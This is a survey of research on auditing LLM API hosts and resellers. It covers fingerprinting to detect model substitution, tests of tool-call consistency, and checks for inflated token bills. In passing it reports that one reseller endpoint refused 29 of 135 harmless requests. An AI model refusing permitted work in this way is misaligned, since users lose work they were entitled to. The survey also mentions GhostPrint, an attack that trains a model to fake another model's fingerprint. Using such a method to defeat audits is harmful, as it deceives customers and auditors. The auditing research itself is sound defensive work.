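Moonshot set the pass mark for F1 at 80% because repeated runs of its own API agreed with each other only about 84% of the time. Two of the 12 outside hosts, Groq and Nebius, scored below it. Nebius's endpoint called a tool about half as often as the official one. Groq's endpoint always used the right format but differed more often from the official one in when it called a tool.

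Low schema accuracy is weak evidence that a host has altered the model. Hosts can run the published parameters with open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang. Together AI and three other hosts scored between 72% and 73%, close to SGLang's score. Moonshot advises hosts to add software that prevents the model from producing badly formed calls. A host without this software would probably score about the same as the plain open-source programs, whether or not it had changed the parameters.

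vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces such a failure to its causes. An engineer ran the official parameters of Kimi K2 in vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. Three faults in the surrounding software were responsible. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the user's text. It also converted empty messages into a form that the prompt template could not handle, and it discarded tool calls whose identifiers departed slightly from the official format. Fixes to the template brought the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's API blocks. Any equality test would have rejected the original set-up, although its parameters were genuine.

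The F1 score is less informative for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering. Moonshot's API called a tool in 1,958 of the 4,000 requests and scored only 76% when compared with itself. A model that called a tool every time would score about 66%, which leaves a useful range of only about ten points. The host Chutes scored 68.1% with 3,657 tool calls, nearly twice the official number, which is clearly abnormal. Novita scored 72.2% against a pass mark of 73%, a shortfall small enough that sampling error could explain it.

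Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with the hosts it tests to sell access to Kimi. Its page *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside evaluation as evidence that the official API is better at tool calls. But Moonshot has published the test program and half of the requests, so hosts can repeat much of the work.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six checks, covering settings, images, long answers and programming as well as tool calls. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, differences between the official API and other hosts were widespread, and wrong decoding settings, such as temperature, caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. Moonshot's API now enforces the recommended settings. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs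 each, so it suits hosts and developers better than ordinary customers.

### Six DeepSeek hosts compared with the official API

The Chinese news report *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* ("Is the AI model you paid for really the one you think it is?", Sina, August 2026) describes an audit by Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. They compared six hosts of DeepSeek's open-weight models with DeepSeek's own API. Tencent also runs a cloud business that competes with several of these hosts.

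The main test sends each of 12 prompts 50 times and asks for one token. It sorts the answers into categories and compares their shares with the probabilities that the official API reports. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over answers of q × log(q / p)

where q is the host's share of an answer and p is the official probability. If the official API gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time and a host gives them 80% and 20% of the time, D is 0.09. If the host always gives the first answer, D is 0.51. Random variation makes D positive even for a faithful host, so Wu and colleagues simulate 20,000 faithful sets of answers and subtract the average result.

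An average can hide occasional large deviations. A second test therefore has the host write 500 tokens at a time, in 20 separate runs, while the official API reports how probable it found each token. The test calculates how surprising the text was compared with what the official model would expect of its own writing. The methods differ greatly in how they divide the work between host and reference:

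| Method | Requests to the host | Work for the reference |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 200 to 250 per test, ten tests per verdict | The same number |
| Rank test | 100 | 10,000 answers |
| Tool choices | 1,000 | 1,000 answers |
| Moonshot's verifier | 4,000 | Official replies to the same requests |
| Wu and colleagues, short answers | 600, one token each | 12 requests |
| Wu and colleagues, long answers | 20, with 500 tokens each | 10,000 scoring requests per host |

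All six hosts differed significantly from the official API in the short-answer test, and a second sample from the official API did not. The last column gives the level that about one long run in 20 exceeded:

| Endpoint | Average D, short answers | High deviation, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's official API | −0.001 | 0.025 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.020 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.054 |
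| Ark | 0.159 | 0.026 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.017 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.048 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.022 |

Aliyun's difference is larger than in the example where the host always gives the first answer. The short-answer results appear stable, since four more rounds at DigitalOcean gave values between 0.12 and 0.15. In the long-answer test, only DigitalOcean and StreamLake stood out clearly. Aliyun, with the largest average difference, varied no more than the official API did.

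Wu and colleagues do not conclude that any host substituted the model. A different version, lower precision or other serving software could each produce these numbers. They also compared the hosts with DeepSeek's own service rather than a copy of the published parameters, so if DeepSeek changed something on its servers, a host that ran the published model faithfully would fail the test.

The differences did not predict accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer, DigitalOcean's endpoint completed 82.6% of the quarter of tasks with the least model output and 13.6% of the quarter with the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional large deviations do more damage in long tasks because each step is another chance for an error. But long tasks are probably harder on any endpoint, and the gap between DigitalOcean's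 endpoint and the comparison endpoints did not grow steadily with length. Time limits and rejected requests could also have lowered the score, and the researchers ran the benchmark and the audit at different times.

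## Whether resellers of closed models deliver the model they sell

An auditor cannot download the parameters of GPT-5 or Gemini, so the only reference for a closed model is the developer's API. The auditor can buy answers from the developer and from a reseller and compare them, but cannot run a compressed copy to see how compression changes the answers, or calculate the exact probability that the model would produce the reseller's text. Customers who live where the developer does not sell may have no official API to compare with.

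### Shadow APIs and their users

*Real Money, Fake Models* audits shadow APIs, which it defines as resellers that use their own credentials, hide their upstream route and get around regional limits. OpenAI's API, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure, marketplaces such as OpenRouter that disclose their routing, and software that forwards a customer's own key.

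To find these services, the researchers began with the papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 called a language model's API, and 21 of those (23%) called a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, collected any new shadow addresses from the code they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. By December 2025 they had identified 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. The true number of papers is probably higher, since the search missed papers without public code. The 23% better indicates how common the practice was, although with a sample of 92 papers the true share could be from 15% to 32%.

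About 80% of the researchers who used the services worked at Chinese institutions, according to 山下 (2026), in *ちまたの“格安GPT”、中身は偽物？* ("Are the cut-price GPTs going around fake inside?"). Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the study was written up. One of the 15 came from a laboratory at a Chinese university, and its catalogue marked some models as coming from unknown sources.

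The researchers audited three popular services that were open to the public, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the eight models the researchers wanted to test, three each from OpenAI and Google and two from DeepSeek. The researchers tested all 24 endpoints between September and December 2025. Service E bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered or distilled (trained to imitate another model). The researchers bought only endpoints that E labelled as official, so the results show E at its best. The researchers do not extend any of these results to the other 14 services.

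### Accuracy and safety scores against the official endpoints

The largest losses were on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. These are the shares of correct answers in the first of three runs:

| Model | Official | A | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 36.9% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.9% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 73.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

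Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 47 percentage points lower through all three reseller services than through Google, while GPT-5-mini did about as well through a reseller as through OpenAI. Service A gave wrong answers to 619 questions that the official Gemini answered correctly, and correct answers to only 22 that the official Gemini got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 40 to 43 points lower through resellers on a test of legal reasoning.

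On two science tests, AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA, the average loss over all eight models was 2.6 points at E, 6.5 at H and 9.8 at A. The largest losses were at A, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points on AIME and DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 39. AIME has only 30 questions, which the researchers asked three times each, so a loss of 40 points means 36 fewer correct answers out of 90. A loss that large is not chance, but a difference of a few points on this test could be.

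The researchers also sent requests that a model should refuse, and had another model score each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and usable it was. On one set of 100 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 officially and about 0.67 at all three resellers. GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at reseller A on the same set, and 0.01 officially and 0.05 at A on a second set of 50. The doubling on the first set and the fivefold increase on the second each amount to about two more harmful replies. The Gemini difference is much larger, but it does not show that the resold model was safer, because less competent replies also get lower scores.

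### How LLMmap identifies a model

A lower score does not identify the model that produced the answers, so the researchers used *LLMmap*, a fingerprinting tool that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) developed for security testing. The tool sends eight queries, which Pasquini and colleagues chose from about 50 candidates because the answers differ between models but stay much the same when one model runs under different system prompts. One of the best queries is "Who created you?". Models often answer it falsely (the open-weight models SOLAR and OpenChat both name OpenAI), but a false answer still helps identify a model that gives it consistently. Other queries ask ethical questions, mix languages, or request something that models refuse in characteristic wording.

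A small neural network turns the eight answers into a signature, which is a list of 384 numbers. In training, the network learned to give similar signatures to answers from the same model under different system prompts, and different signatures to answers from different models. To identify an unknown endpoint, the auditor calculates its distance from every signature in a database:

D = square root of the sum of (u_i − v_i)²

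where u is the endpoint's signature and v is a stored one. The smallest D gives the match. Auditors can add a new model to the database without retraining the network.

Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on 42 models, using system prompts absent from its training data. The version that picks from a fixed list identified the model correctly 95.3% of the time. The version with a database did so 91% of the time, or 81% for a model added after training. Most errors were between closely related models, such as Llama 3 70B and a fine-tuned copy of it.

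### What the fingerprints showed at 24 endpoints

*Real Money, Fake Models* extended the database to 60 models for its audit. An endpoint failed if its nearest match was a model other than the one it advertised. It was unusually distant if the match was right but its distance D was more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's. GPT-5-mini at A, for example, had a distance of 18.63, against 14.57 for OpenAI's own endpoint, a ratio of 1.28. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and three more (12.50%) were unusually distant.

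The failures differ in what they suggest about the reseller:

| Nearest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | GPT-5 at A and E (GLM-4-9B), GPT-4o-mini at H (Qwen2.5-7B), DeepSeek-Chat at H (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Another version or mode of DeepSeek's model | DeepSeek-Chat at A, DeepSeek-Reasoner at A and H |
| A model with a higher official price | GPT-4o-mini at A (GPT-4o), GPT-5-mini at H (GPT-5), Gemini 2.0 Flash at A and E (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

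A reseller trying to save money would not normally deliver a more expensive model, so some of the last four may be errors by the tool. (Service A could have afforded it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it charged seven times the official price.)

The case for substitution is strongest for GPT-4o-mini at H. Its signature matched Qwen2.5-7B's more closely than the official endpoint's signature matched GPT-4o-mini's. Its answers also failed Gao and colleagues' equality test on both science benchmarks, and its AIME score fell sharply. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on its own, it scored 3.3% on AIME, against 14.4% for the official GPT-4o-mini, but the two were within two points of each other on GPQA. A customer who checked only GPQA would probably not have noticed the replacement.

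The match for GPT-5 is much less believable. Endpoints at A and E resembled GLM-4-9B, but they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME, which a nine-billion-parameter model could hardly do. Their distances from GLM-4-9B, 20.9 and 23.5, were also much larger than the official endpoint's distance of 13.1 from GPT-5. Both endpoints failed the equality test, so their answers differed from OpenAI's, but it is unknown which model they were running.

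### False alarms among faithful endpoints

To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints. Three ran the advertised model, and three ran a substitute of a kind seen in the audit, such as GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5.

| | LLMmap | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful endpoints wrongly flagged | 3% | 4.67% |
| Substitutes missed | 5% | 18.67% |
| Expected false alarms among 24 faithful endpoints | 0.7 | 1.1 |
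| Chance of at least one false alarm among the 24 | 52% | 68% |

One LLMmap failure among the 24 endpoints would therefore have meant almost nothing, but there were eleven. If all 24 had been faithful, the chance of so many failures would be less than one in a billion. The researchers also ran the equality test 66 times across four sets of questions. It rejected 40 times, when about three rejections would be expected from faithful endpoints.

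There is reason to doubt that the 3% used in this calculation holds in the field. The faithful endpoints in the check covered only three models, all in the database. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 faithful endpoints, or 31%. At that rate, 24 faithful endpoints would produce 7.5 failures on average, and 11 or more about 10% of the time. When Fang and colleagues added system prompts and other ordinary changes, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 faithful endpoints. They were testing a rival to their own method and had set it up differently from the shadow API audit, so their rate may not apply to that audit either. But resellers often add system prompts, so the count of 11 is weaker evidence of substitution than the 3% suggests. The evidence is stronger where accuracy also fell, as for GPT-4o-mini at H.

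### Why Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint but failed the medical test

All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints had the right nearest match, although A was one of the three that were unusually distant. Yet they lost more than half of their correct answers in medicine. The cause could lie in the model's settings, in a different model, or in the test:

- **Less reasoning.** The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or cut its reasoning to save money. Short fingerprint queries might not reveal this. But DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering, scored 73% on the same questions, so a lack of reasoning alone would hardly explain 37%. The number of tokens per answer also varied at least as much at A and H as at Google on both science tests, which is not what one would expect with reasoning off.
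- **Lost answers.** If the resellers cut replies short, some would contain no answer and count as wrong. About 56% of replies would have to be lost in this way to bring 83.8% down to 37%. In the one medical example that the researchers print, however, all three services chose the same wrong letter in all three runs.
- **A close relative.** The database did not include Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model that was on sale at the time. LLMmap might match it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its nearest relative on file.
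- **Selective routing.** A reseller could send some kinds of request to the real model and others elsewhere.
- **A fault in the comparison.** Google's endpoint and the resellers' did not receive identical settings. If the test software also mishandled the resellers' Gemini replies, all three would appear equally bad.

The three services scored within 0.7 points of each other, which suggests they had something in common. They may all have bought from one supplier, but that would not show what the supplier did. The fault also seems to depend on the type of question, since E's average loss on the science tests was so small that a similar collapse there is unlikely.

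The published data cannot separate these explanations because the token counts and response times cover only the science tests. Saved medical replies, with their lengths and reasons for stopping, would show whether answers were missing. Running the official model with its reasoning off, and sending it requests in the resellers' format, would test two more explanations. The equality test found no difference on AIME for any of the three endpoints, but this is of little help because it also found none for Gemini 2.5 Pro at A, which had lost 40 points on the same questions.

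### Inconsistency, substitution and deceptive claims

The researchers use three terms for their findings. An endpoint is *inconsistent* if its answers, accuracy or speed differ from the official one's, whatever the reason. They report evidence of *substitution* only if the endpoint's fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they say such a match supports a conclusion about the model without proving it. A company makes a *deceptive model claim* if it sells an endpoint under one model's name and the fingerprint matches another model. The term does not imply that the company intended to deceive.

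By these definitions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent at all three services, but there was no evidence of substitution. The third term needs no more evidence than the second, since every endpoint in the audit was sold under a model's name, so the word "deceptive" is misleading. Most readers will take it as a claim about intent, the highest of the five levels, but the evidence supports at most a claim about model identity. GPT-5 at A and E meets the definition of a deceptive claim even though the match to GLM-4-9B is probably wrong.

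### Asking for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, short for Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint, tests whether a reseller's endpoint recalls obscure facts in the same way as the official one, without trying to identify the substitute. For example, it asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 consistently gives as 126°C. The facts must be obscure enough that models often give different answers, but not so obscure that a model's own answers vary. The answers don't have to be correct, only consistent. When Fang and colleagues tested four models on such facts, each repeated its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

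The audit has three stages:

1. The official model proposes numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy, and answers each question three times. The auditor keeps questions with three matching answers, and usually drops those that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
2. The auditor asks the official model all the remaining questions again and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. The upper limit of a 99% confidence bound on that rate becomes p₀, the most disagreement that a faithful endpoint should show.
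3. The auditor sends the questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches, k out of n valid answers. A binomial test gives the probability of k or more mismatches if the true rate were p₀. Below 5%, the auditor flags the endpoint.

The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions. The official model gave inconsistent answers to about three of them (1.3%), which makes p₀ about 4.4%. At that p₀, a reseller's endpoint fails if it has 16 or more mismatches (7.1%). One reseller's endpoint passed with a mismatch rate of 5.4%, and another's failed with 13.4%.

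Fang and colleagues tested KBF on every pairing of 16 models, with one model advertised and the other substituted for it. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. It detected 72 of the 85 in which the substitute was in a higher price class, because a stronger model can also answer many of the questions that the weaker one can. KBF flagged none of the 16 faithful endpoints and none of 28 in a later round, but with only 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Preparing the questions for six leading models cost $7.07, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, costs about $0.67.

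KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the seven sold Claude models, and none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints was flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, about two of the 28 would be flagged by chance, and Fang and colleagues mark two of the seven as close to the threshold. The clearest case was a platform whose Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 endpoints disagreed with the official answers 48% and 44% of the time. An added system prompt is an unlikely explanation for such high rates, because mismatches rose only to about 5% when Fang and colleagues queried Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through a programming tool with very long instructions. They still treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of which model ran or what the reseller intended.

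### Missing models and ageing fingerprints

LLMmap always finds a nearest match, even when the true model is not in its database. Pasquini and colleagues therefore added a step to detect signatures that are too far from all the stored ones, and it was right about 82% of the time. The shadow API audit used its 1.25 threshold for a similar purpose, but only when the nearest model was the advertised one. It did not check the 11 mismatches this way, so it could report GLM-4-9B when the advertised model was GPT-5. KBF compares the reseller only with the official model, so it can detect a substitute that nobody has catalogued, but it cannot identify that substitute. A determined reseller might defeat either kind of test. Fang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

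Fingerprints also become outdated when the developer updates the official model. Fang and colleagues repeated their tests on faithful endpoints and found all 16 still consistent with their stored answers after seven weeks. At nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B's answers differed from its earlier ones 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%, and its developer's API showed the same shift. After 179 days, 10 of 11 endpoints were still consistent, but GLM-5's disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor using the old answers would have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller. Querying the official endpoint again on the day of the audit prevents this mistake, as long as the reseller has also moved to the new version.

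### Resellers that substitute only some requests

When a reseller substitutes only some requests and the auditor knows the substitute, the mismatches give an estimate of its share:

share = (reseller's mismatch rate − official rate) / (substitute's rate − official rate)

Suppose the official model contradicts its own stored answers 4% of the time and the reseller contradicts them 18% of the time. If a substitute model would contradict them 60% of the time, it must be answering 14/56, or 25%, of the reseller's requests. If the substitute knows more of the same facts and would contradict the stored answers only 32% of the time, its share must be 50%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* estimates the substitute model and its share together by finding the pair that makes the observed answers most probable, assuming that the share stays constant. Zhang and colleagues' method can estimate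 the share only if the auditor already has samples from the substitute.

In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF had a 95% chance of detecting a cheap substitute once it handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of similar quality, the required share was 22% to 55%. A reseller who diverted one request in ten would probably go undetected.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 for such changes. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the results with new answers from the official endpoint. Nine resellers' accuracy differed significantly from the official endpoint's on at least one model. At the worst reseller, the model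 sold as Claude Opus 5 was right 41% of the time, compared with 100% at the official endpoint.

Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later. Nine were flagged both times, five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five had shown only small differences from the official model, which chance could explain. At one reseller, GPT-6 Astra went from slightly better than the official model to 25 points worse. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. An older model answering part of the traffic would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not identify one.

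Other deviations had more innocent explanations. One endpoint failed only because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and another behaved as if the reseller had put a programming assistant's instructions before the questions. Passing the test was also weak evidence that an endpoint served only the advertised model. Wu and colleagues tried mixing in answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. Their test detected the mixture only 4% of the time when Luna supplied 25% of the answers, and 78% of the time when it supplied 50%.

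It is unclear how well a reseller's price predicts whether it delivers the model it sells. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of ten that did not, a difference that could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Fang and colleagues compared cheaper and more expensive endpoints for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same seven platforms and flagged five of the cheaper endpoints and one of the more expensive ones. The shadow API audit found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, but with 24 endpoints it could have missed a moderate one.

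### Consequences for published research

If a paper reports results for GPT-4 that came through a shadow API, neither the researchers nor their readers can be sure which model produced them. As a result, a study of medical advice might conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash is far worse than it is, or a safety study might underestimate how often the official model gives harmful answers.

Nobody knows how many of the 187 papers have wrong results. The audit covered three of the 17 services in late 2025, and many of the papers are older and used other models. Services change suppliers, so an endpoint's behaviour in 2025 is weak evidence of what it delivered in 2023. *Real Money, Fake Models* assumes that 30% of the papers, or about 56, would need their experiments repeated, and estimates that this would cost $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. Papers that used a model only for a minor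 step, such as rewording text, may not be affected.

The researchers did not publish the list of papers. They saw no reason to infer misconduct, since the risk was not widely known when most of the papers' authors did their work and no rule required them to check an endpoint. The researchers have been privately suggesting that these authors verify the endpoint or repeat the experiments on an official one. For new studies, they recommend stating the endpoint's full address, the model version and the dates of access, testing the endpoint before and during data collection, and publishing the raw replies. Others can later compare saved replies with the official model's answers if the developer still offers that version.

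## Checking token bills and detecting shared caches

A reseller that delivers the right model can still send a wrong bill. Sellers usually set one price per token for input, a lower one for cached input (text that the server has recently processed and can reuse) and a higher one for output. With n for the numbers of tokens and p for the prices per token,

cost = (n_input − n_cached) × p_input + n_cached × p_cached + n_output × p_output

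In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to a set of GPT-4o conversations through OpenAI's own API. OpenAI reported 139,025 input tokens, of which 67,705 were cached, and 201,060 output tokens. At $2.50 per million tokens for uncached input, $1.25 for cached input and $10 for output, the total is $0.18 + $0.08 + $2.01 = $2.27, which matches the actual charge.

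Anyone can check this multiplication. The token counts are harder to check because the seller supplies them:

| Part of the bill | How a customer can check it | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Total charge | Multiply the reported counts by the listed prices and compare with the fall in the account balance | A disclosed fee, a recent price change, charges for failed attempts |
| Input | Count the prompt, or send the same one to the official API | Formatting tokens, an added system prompt |
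| Cached input | Send the same long text twice and see whether the cached count rises | The stored copy expired, or the request went to another server |
| Visible output | Recount with the model's public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens | The model split the text in an unusual way |
| Hidden reasoning | No direct check | Reasoning length varies from one attempt to the next |

A bill that matches the reported token counts is weak evidence that the counts are right. *AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools* (2026) compared the two for 40 requests to Claude and Gemini and found no difference. But each provider supplies both numbers, so a match shows only that its records are consistent.

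### Extra input tokens at resellers

In tests of 20 resellers, Wu and colleagues compared input token counts with the official API's for identical requests. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official API reported 36 input tokens, two resellers reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. Each of the three listed 4,224 tokens as cached. At the official price per token, with cached tokens at a tenth of that price, the 4,416-token input would cost about 17 times as much as the 36-token input.

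A reseller that adds a long system prompt would report a fixed surplus of tokens, most of them cached. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from the reseller that seemed to insert a programming assistant's instructions. False accounting could produce the same numbers. Three resellers also reported slightly fewer tokens than the official API for Claude Opus 5, so some of the smaller differences may come from how resellers count tokens.

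Wu and colleagues could compare the charges with the account balance at six resellers, and all six had charged exactly the listed price for the reported tokens. Only one of the six was among the five resellers with large surpluses, so it is the only one where they confirmed that the extra tokens were billed. Even this does not establish overcharging, because the reseller may have sent 4,000 tokens of instructions to the model. In that case it had to pay for them, and its terms may allow it to pass on the cost. To show overcharging, an auditor would need evidence that the model never processed the tokens or that the contract did not permit the charge.

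### One text with several token counts

There is usually more than one way to build a word from the tokens in a model's vocabulary. The answer "Damascus" can be two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", or four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way, but pays twice as much for the four-token version.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analyse the incentive this creates. In their model, the provider's profit on an answer is

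profit = price per token × reported tokens − cost of generating the answer − cost of misreporting

The cost of generating an answer depends on the tokens the model actually produced, so each extra token on the bill is nearly pure profit. Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport. A provider that charges 20% less per token than an honest rival but reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer, and its lower advertised price attracts customers.

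Recounting the text with a public tokenizer would reveal large overcounts. It cannot settle small differences, because models occasionally generate text using a different token split from the one the tokenizer would produce. The company behind a closed model could also publish a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

Publishing the probability of every token would make misreporting harder. Many providers use top-p sampling, in which the model chooses only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A reported token from outside that set would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split of a text into tokens that passes this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. In simulations with Llama 3.2 1B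 on 600 prompts, at a high temperature of 1.3, a simple method overcharged by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The researchers did not test whether any company does this.

Charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport how an answer was split into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on the characters in the text do this. If a model averages one token per four characters, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The provider keeps the same average margin but loses money on answers with few characters per token, which are often in languages other than English. For Llama 3.2 1B and a provider with a 20% margin, 92.4% of answers would still be profitable. The provider could also earn more by making the model wordier, which charging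 by the character doesn't prevent.

An outside auditor can also test the reported splits statistically. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) developed a test based on martingales, the mathematics of fair games, and proved that it eventually detects any policy of misreporting. In tests of this type, the auditor in effect bets against the provider's honesty with every reply. If the provider is honest, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the auditor's stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore keep querying until the evidence is strong enough without raising the false-positive rate, whereas most of the tests described so far need a fixed number of queries.

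### Hidden reasoning tokens

Auditors cannot recount tokens when the company withholds the text. Models that reason before answering often write ten or more reasoning tokens for each answer token, according to *CoIn* (2025). Companies bill for these reasoning tokens as output but show at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request with 2,624 hidden tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes the auditor's task as judging, without the reasoning text, whether the reported token count is reasonable and whether the reasoning contributed to the answer.

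CoIn gives this task to a third party. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with a hash tree, a set of digests that fixes the text without publishing it. The auditor samples a few blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the tokens inside them and the final answer. PALACE, a 2025 predictive auditing method, needs no access to the reasoning. It trains a model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question and the answer, and flags reported counts that are far from the prediction. A flagged count may still be honest, which is hard to rule out because a model may reach the same answer after a short or a long chain of reasoning.

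*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two methods and the martingale test share the weakness of relying on evidence that the provider supplies. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed receipts for each request, which would also reveal a bill that counts one receipt twice or omits another. This scheme also requires the provider's cooperation.

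### Padded answers

A seller can also count tokens correctly but make answers longer than necessary. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for this without a reference copy. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. On a normal endpoint, the second answer might grow from 200 tokens to 1,200. If the seller has already lengthened the answers, it might grow only from 1,500 to 1,700, because the model is already unlikely to stop early. The auditor compares the average increase over many questions.

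On four open-weight models, the audit detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, 13.4 percentage points better than the rank test. It flagged fewer than 2% of normal endpoints, including those with an ordinary system prompt asking the model to be helpful or safe. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as padding, even if the seller wanted to improve them, so a flagged seller may simply believe that customers like thorough explanations.

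### GateScope's measurements of ten gateways

GateScope, a program by Lin and colleagues, checks for several of these problems together. They used it on ten unnamed commercial gateways (marketplaces or resellers). To learn how each model normally behaves, they first sent 55 questions to the official APIs of 24 models, repeating each question 12 times per model. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, geography and events from 2021 to 2025. Each answer had to list its reasoning steps, and a separate classifier for each model used features such as correctness, number of steps and length to recognise that model.

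The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.932 on all 55 questions and 0.968 on the 12 most useful for each model. F1 combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of true cases found. The classifiers did not mistake any of five models absent from the training data for a known one. With 275 answers per model from each gateway, the classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5 answers from the official API, compared with 89% to 97% at five gateways and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% at four others. The lowest figures suggest that another model answered some requests. But Lin and colleagues measured the error rates on official APIs, without the system prompts that gateways may add.

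In the billing test, eight gateways charged exactly the expected amount for GPT-4o, one charged 7.6% more and one charged 62.8% more. Lin and colleagues found nothing in the gateways' documentation that disclosed such deviations. A price change could have contributed to the excess, as could charges for failed attempts, since GateScope resends a failed request up to 15 times. The customer would need an itemised bill to distinguish these from an overcharge.

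A gap of zero does not show that a gateway is honest either, because Lin and colleagues calculated the expected cost from the gateway's own token counts. One gateway with no gap reported 365,097 output tokens for the standard GPT-4o conversations, 82% more than OpenAI did. It may have overcounted, padded the answers or used a wordier model. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, so recounting the tokens in the saved answers would show whether the gateway had overcounted.

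The same conversations tested whether gateways dropped earlier messages to save money. In each 25-turn conversation, the user told the model its favourite toy, later changed it and finally asked about it. GPT-4o answered correctly in all five runs on OpenAI's own API, but at one gateway only one or two of the five runs passed the final checks. GPT-4o mini failed most of the final checks even on OpenAI's API, so a failure is evidence against a gateway only if the official model passes.

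Gateways also reused less cached text. OpenAI's API reported 48.7% of GPT-4o's input as cached, while the gateways reported between 0% and 34.7%. Losing the cache discount entirely would add only about 4% to the bill at the start of this section, because most of the cost is output. Response times varied greatly at one gateway, but Lin and colleagues measured them from a single location and included retry time, so they did not attribute the variation to a change of model.

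### Making dishonesty unprofitable

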